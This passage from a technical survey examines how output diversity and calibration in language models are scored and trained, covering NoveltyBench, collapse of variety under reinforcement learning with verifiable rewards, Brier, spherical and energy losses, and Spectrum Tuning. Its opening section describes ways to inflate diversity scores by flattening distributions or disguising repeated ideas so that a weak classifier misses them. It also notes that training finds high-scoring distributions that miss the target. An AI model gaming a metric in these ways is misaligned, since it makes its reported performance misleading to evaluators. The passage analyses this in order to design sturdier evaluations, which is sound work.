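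A developer can therefore raise these scores by flattening the model's distribution. If each answer is a single token, raising Matched's temperature from 1 to 2 increases its diversity from 0.90 to 0.97 but lowers its Brier score from 0.30 to 0.29. A high count can also be wrong, as the make-believe die shows. Ten rolls of a fair 20-sided die show eight different numbers on average, and all ten differ only 6.5% of the time. A model with its earlier rolls in context could get a perfect count of ten every time by avoiding repeats.

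Padding with variants inflates the count when the classifier is weak. Suppose a model gives one idea in ten different wordings, and the classifier recognises each equivalent pair 80% of the time, with independent errors. NoveltyBench's procedure would then find 2.0 classes on average. If the developer disguised the idea well enough to cut the recognition rate to 50%, the procedure would find 3.2, more than GPT-4o's count in 2025. Measures based on shared words are even easier to inflate, because substituting synonyms is enough.

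Quality ratings limit this kind of gaming, but not always by much. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes quality in its test of creativity because random words would otherwise look very creative. Diversity coverage also includes quality, but its lowest rating is 1, not 0, so fifty different pieces of nonsense would score 10%, while one perfect answer given 50 times would score 2%. NoveltyBench's utility handles this case better, giving 1.0 to ten pieces of nonsense and 2.24 to the repeated perfect answer.

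An evaluator can remove the reward for excess variety by comparing the model's rate of repeats with the target's. The collision ratio of Skobelev and colleagues, which divides the first rate by the second, is 3.33 for Collapsed, 1 for Matched and 0.83 for Even. They also prove that the difference between the two rates is at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the model. A model with a nearly perfect logarithmic score must therefore have nearly the right amount of variety, though a model with the right amount of variety can still score poorly.

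### When the widest spread is what users want

For brainstorming, it may not matter that these measures score Even higher than Matched. Someone who wants to see every option gains nothing from a second copy of A. In ten samples, Even produces all four valid answers 78% of the time and Matched only 55%. Developers who generate synthetic training data may also want rare cases to appear as often as common ones, so that the system trains on enough of them.

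Whether this defence holds depends on how the answers are used. If the synthetic answers are meant to replace a survey, Even overstates D's share by a factor of two and a half. Zhang and colleagues do not settle how much variety users want, and note that a consistent answer may be better for a question like which car to buy.

If the valid answers are known, an evaluator who wants the widest valid spread can use an even distribution over them as the target and keep a proper score. The Brier score then still ranks Even above Careless, whereas the entropy measure gives both a diversity of 1. For open-ended prompts, counting distinct valid answers is more practical, as Sorensen and colleagues do on 22 tasks in *Spectrum Tuning*. People should then check a sample of the answer pairs that the classifier labels different, especially pairs from the model with the highest count.

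## What happens when models are trained on these scores

Training searches for ways to raise a score far more thoroughly than a developer adjusting the temperature by hand. If a distribution far from the target can earn a high score, training is therefore much more likely than an ordinary evaluation to find it.

### Correctness rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a correct answer usually earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is pass@1. Collapsed, Matched and Even all reach the maximum of 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that infinitely many distributions reach this maximum whenever at least two answers are correct. A model can reach it by always giving the same correct answer or by giving any mixture of correct answers.

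Because these distributions tie, the result depends on the path that training takes, and that path favours answers the model already gives often. Consider a simple model that stores one adjustable number per answer and makes the answer's probability proportional to the exponential of that number. If training takes small steps in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, each step raises a correct answer's number in proportion to

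P(y) × (share of answers that are wrong)

An answer that the model gives four times as often as another therefore gets four times the increase. The table shows how training changes a model that starts with the valid answers in the right proportions but gives the invalid answer X a fifth of the time.

| | A | B | C | D | X | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
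| 99% correct | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| 99.9% correct | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.18 |
| In the limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |

The Brier score improves at first because the errors disappear, then falls as probability shifts from the other answers to A. Reaching 99.9% takes about nine times as many steps as reaching 99%, so most of the training adds almost no accuracy and lowers the Brier score by a third.

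As in preference training, developers often subtract from the reward a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. All correct answers have the same reward, so the best distribution keeps their starting proportions, whereas a majority preference would exaggerate the differences between those proportions. As β approaches zero, the best distribution approaches the starting model with its wrong answers removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. The filtered model is Matched for the model in the table and Even for Careless, because the penalty preserves the starting proportions whether or not those proportions are right.

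A real model may not be able to match the filtered model. Dymetman argues that a network can easily learn to produce one correct text by making each next token nearly certain. Keeping many correct texts in the right proportions is much harder, because the next-token probabilities have to be right at every point where the texts diverge. When β is small, a slight gain in correctness outweighs a large loss of variety, so training tends towards a few memorised answers.

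A toy experiment illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, which are correct if the first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The model is given only the previous symbol when choosing the next, so it can't compare the last symbol with the first. As β shrank, the model's entropy fell from about 3.1 to 0.04, and it eventually produced one sequence 99.6% of the time. Matching the filtered model would require moving 67% of its probability to other sequences, but a different model of the same kind would have required moving at most 37%.

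A less restricted model, which could represent the filtered model exactly, also collapsed at small β. Starting it from a solution found with a larger β reduced the collapse substantially. Dymetman describes the general argument as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

### Where and when variety disappears

Training on real mathematics problems produces a pattern similar to the one in the table. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs (passes through the training problems), with eight attempts at each problem per epoch. Between epochs 5 and 20, the average pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

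They explain this as overtraining. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which implies a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often. The estimate can be too high, but this happens too rarely to undermine the argument. For example, a problem with a true success rate of 0.2% has a pass@256 of only 0.40, and eight attempts at it include a success only 1.6% of the time.

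Chen and colleagues tested their explanation by training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. This training could only make the failed solutions less likely, yet pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Training on problems with more successes produced larger declines. Ordinary training also made some problems solvable that the base model had never solved in 256 attempts, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. So a trained model may have learned something new even if its base model overtakes it at large k, as Yue and colleagues found.

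Models can lose much of their output diversity before any correctness reward is involved. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released the intermediate versions and the training data. The Think versions write out their reasoning before answering, and the Instruct versions answer directly. Both were trained to imitate example answers, then on preferences, and then with reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

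To measure variety, the researchers drew 16 answers for each prompt in 15 tasks and averaged the cosine distances between the answers' embeddings. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| | Imitation | Preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

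Training Think to imitate about 2.3 million answers from two other models removed most of the variety in its answers. Instruct's examples came from more sources, and the researchers conclude that the breadth of the data affects where the collapse happens. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the two sets of examples also differed in other ways and Instruct's training started from the version of Think that had already collapsed.

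RL-Zero's small loss can be consistent with the drop in pass@256 that Chen and colleagues measured. The average distance between 16 answers hardly changes when a rare solution disappears, but pass@256 depends on such solutions.

Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of programming tasks. For stories, the final Think and Instruct models beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons but lost 63% of the base model's variety. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety but beat the base model only about half the time.

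Switching off Think's written reasoning didn't restore the variety, and it lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 18%. The loss of variety therefore seems to come from what the model has learned rather than from the format of its replies.

### Brier and spherical scores as losses

Most language models begin their training on a proper score, since predicting the next token of human text by cross-entropy means maximising the logarithmic score. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, replaced it with the Brier score or the spherical score, which is also strictly proper:

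spherical(P, y) = P(y) / √(Σ P(x)²)

On the example prompt, Matched averages 0.55, Even 0.50, Careless 0.45 and Collapsed 0.40. Both formulas contain a sum over all possible answers, which nobody can compute for whole texts, so the researchers scored each next token separately. The model already computes a probability for every possible next token. A model that gets all the next-token distributions right also has the right distribution over texts.

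Among the translation and summarisation models that the researchers trained from scratch, those trained on the logarithmic score learned fastest and gave the best results, and those trained on the Brier score did worst. One likely reason is that the logarithmic score gives a much stronger learning signal at the start. If 32,000 tokens are equally likely, it pushes the correct token's raw number up about 16,000 times as strongly as the Brier score does. The researchers also used training settings that others had chosen for the logarithmic score, which may have favoured it.

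The alternatives did better as a second stage of training. When the researchers taught LLaMA-7B to follow instructions, using the Brier score raised its average translation quality from 17.6 to 20.9 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human translations. For LLaMA-13B, the average rose from 20.7 to 22.4. These gains don't show that the variety in the models' translations was better calibrated, because the software searched for one high-probability translation of each sentence and BLEU measured only that translation.

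Proper scores can disagree about imperfect models in training, as they do in evaluation. When training of a translation model switched from the logarithmic score to the Brier or spherical score, both of those scores improved but the logarithmic score got significantly worse.

The new scores also penalized models too little for ruling out unlikely tokens. Developers often use smoothing, which trains a model to leave a little probability on every token. In an example with 100 possible tokens, Shao and colleagues calculate that failing to do so lowers the Brier score only from 0.812 to 0.802 and the spherical score from 0.9011 to 0.9010, while the logarithmic score falls from −0.78 to minus infinity. They solved the problem by adding a logarithmic penalty for tokens whose probability fell below the minimum set by smoothing.

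### The energy loss

In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao and colleagues also needed a new loss for the vector-predicting model that they evaluated with BrierLM. Each vector usually stands for four tokens. The loss is twice the fair energy score:

loss = (2/NM) Σ ‖sample − target‖ − [1/(N(N−1))] Σ ‖sample − other sample‖

The model draws N = 8 samples at each step, each from its own random noise. The samples are therefore independent, unlike those of the weather networks whose training exploited a fair score by adjusting members together. The M = 100 targets all come from the one text that actually came next, not from 100 different continuations. Each target is that text's vector with substantial random noise added, and averaging over many of them makes the loss less erratic.

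The main gain was a reduction in computation. A model with 371 million parameters scored 5.72 on BrierLM, against 6.05 for an ordinary model with 281 million, but needed 44% less computation to train and 34% less to run. This reduction came from handling four tokens at once. With one token per vector, the new model needed more computation than an ordinary model and still performed worse. The largest version learned more slowly at first.

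Most of the reported difficulties concerned the vectors. An encoder converts text to vectors, and a decoder converts them back. If the researchers trained the two only to reproduce the text, a tiny error in a vector could decode into unrelated text. A standard method of smoothing the vector space left 71 of the 128 dimensions carrying only noise, and BrierLM fell from 3.99 to 3.48 in a small test model. Forcing every dimension to carry information, and hiding parts of the input and the vector during training, raised the score to 4.70.

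The energy loss worked as a training signal here, but its value depends on the vector space, so it can't compare models that use different encoders. Neither the energy loss nor the coverage loss TARP-CvM works directly on sampled tokens.

### Training on many answers to the same request

Another way to train for calibrated variety is to keep the logarithmic score and change the data. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen and colleagues collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including survey opinions, poems and draws from random distributions. Each training text describes a task and then lists many outputs in random order, which the model learns to predict. It has only the description to go on when predicting the first output, so it scores best by spreading its probability over everything that fits the description.

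The researchers applied this training to pretrained Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They then drew 100 outputs for each of 22 new tasks where a program could check whether an output was valid. The table shows the average number of distinct valid outputs by what the prompt contained.

| | Description only | Three examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned models | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
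| Pretrained models | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |

The method helps most when the prompt contains no examples. In that case, pretrained models usually give invalid outputs, while instruction-tuned ones mostly repeat themselves. With examples, a plain pretrained model comes close to the new method.

The training didn't reward a higher count, and the trained models also came closer to known targets. This suggests that the count didn't rise simply because they spread their answers too widely. In 21 comparisons on new datasets, they matched the target distribution significantly better than the pretrained models in ten, about equally well in ten and worse in one. Instruction-tuned models were further from the target than pretrained ones on every dataset.

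On general tests, the trained models did about as well as the pretrained ones, but usually worse than the instruction-tuned ones. They often ignored precise requests such as "In five words". On one of two sets of open-ended chat prompts, they had no significant advantage over the pretrained model.

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) instead starts from models already trained as assistants and trains them on a much narrower task: producing one random number from a distribution named in the prompt, such as a normal distribution with a given mean. The researchers compared two kinds of training target on 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters.

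With soft targets, the model is trained on the correct probability of every possible next token. If the valid answers are 7, 10, 11 and 12, all equally likely, and each digit is a token, the first digit should be 1 with 75% probability. With hard targets, the model is trained only on numbers drawn from the distribution, so it needs many draws to learn the same probabilities. Training took 189 steps with soft targets and 1,988 with hard targets. With equal numbers of steps, the results were statistically indistinguishable.

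Both versions reduced the error on new distributions by a median factor of two to four. On 102 ordinary-language prompts, such as requests for a city or an animal, with 100 samples each, the share of distinct answers also rose significantly for eight of the 12 models. For Qwen3-14B, it rose from 10.9% to 49.1% with soft targets. It fell for both Llama models. These prompts have no agreed target distribution, so the results don't show whether the new amount of variety is right.

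On NoveltyBench, utility also rose for eight of the 12 models. GPT-OSS-20B gave more distinct answers, but they were less useful, so its utility fell from 3.79 to 2.18 with soft targets. The clearest loss of ability was in arithmetic, possibly because the models had been trained to give short answers without reasoning. On a combined score for five general tests, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.46 to 0.33 with soft targets, while Qwen3-14B rose from 0.68 to 0.72.

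### Several answers in one reply

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains a model to list K different answers in one reply, each with a confidence qᵢ that it is correct. The reward is

number of correct answers − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

where cᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 otherwise. The squared errors are a Brier penalty, so for any given list the best confidences are the true probabilities.

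Repeated sampling estimates a model's probabilities from how often it gives each answer. When the model instead lists answers with its stated confidences, an evaluator can score a single reply. The answers in a list can also depend on one another, which would make a fair score invalid. A model could return the same list every time and still earn the maximum score. A fixed list suits a doctor who reads all the suggested diagnoses, but it doesn't help if many users each take only the first answer, because they all get the same one.

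More than one list can earn the highest reward. Suppose a model lists three answers to the example prompt. If every valid answer counts as correct, any three valid answers with full confidence earn the maximum of 3. If an answer counts only when it matches a hidden reference, the best list is A, B and C with calibrated confidences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which leaves out D.

The researchers trained one version of Qwen3-8B to give a list of three answers and compared it with a version trained to give one answer with a confidence, which they sampled three times. On medical cases, the lists contained more correct diagnoses on average (0.77 against 0.65) and took 510 tokens instead of 1,378. But the first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. On programming tasks, the lists did better on both measures. They contained 1.38 correct programs on average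 against 0.89, and the first program was right 48% of the time against 27%.

Listing answers also increased variety across separate replies. In a version without confidences, ten lists of three contained about eight different diagnoses, whereas 30 single answers contained about four.

The Brier penalty didn't always produce calibrated confidences. On questions with missing information, the model's three answers included the right one less than 30% of the time, yet its confidences tended to add up to 1. A lower total would have received a better reward, but training didn't explore enough alternatives to change the model's existing tendency.

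### How the scores held up

The table separates the optimum that theory predicts from what the experiments measured.

| Training signal | Optimum in theory | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Any mixture of correct answers | Pass@256 fell while pass@1 barely rose |
| Correctness with a small penalty for leaving the starting model | The starting model without its errors | Collapse in a toy model |
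| Brier or spherical score for each token | The target | Better translations after fine-tuning, but a worse logarithmic score |
| Energy loss | The target | Similar BrierLM for less computation |
| Logarithmic score on many answers per request | The target | More variety and closer matches to known distributions, with some loss of ability |
| Correct answers in a list, with a Brier penalty | The likeliest answers with honest confidences | More correct answers, but poor confidences on hard questions |

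The logarithmic score has the best measured results for calibrated variety, but the data mattered as much as the score. When Sorensen and colleagues trained models with the same loss on ordinary questions that test knowledge and ability, the models gave 12.7 distinct valid outputs from a description alone. Models trained on the same amount of data with many answers per request gave 21.8. A proper score can only teach a model the distribution in its training data, so training it to imitate two other models, as Think did, teaches it their narrow range.

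In theory, developers could also use the two-sample Brier count as a reward for whole answers. Each sample would earn a point for matching the reference and lose a point for matching the other sample, so an answer y would earn Q(y) − P(y) on average. This average is positive for answers the model gives too rarely, negative for those it gives too often, and zero for every answer once the model reaches the target. None of the experiments above tested this.

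Even this reward couldn't get Collapsed to answer B, C or D. Its A's would earn −0.6 on average, but reinforcement learning adjusts a model using the answers it samples, and Collapsed never samples the other three. Developers would have to start from a model that still gives the rarer answers, or add examples of them to the training data.
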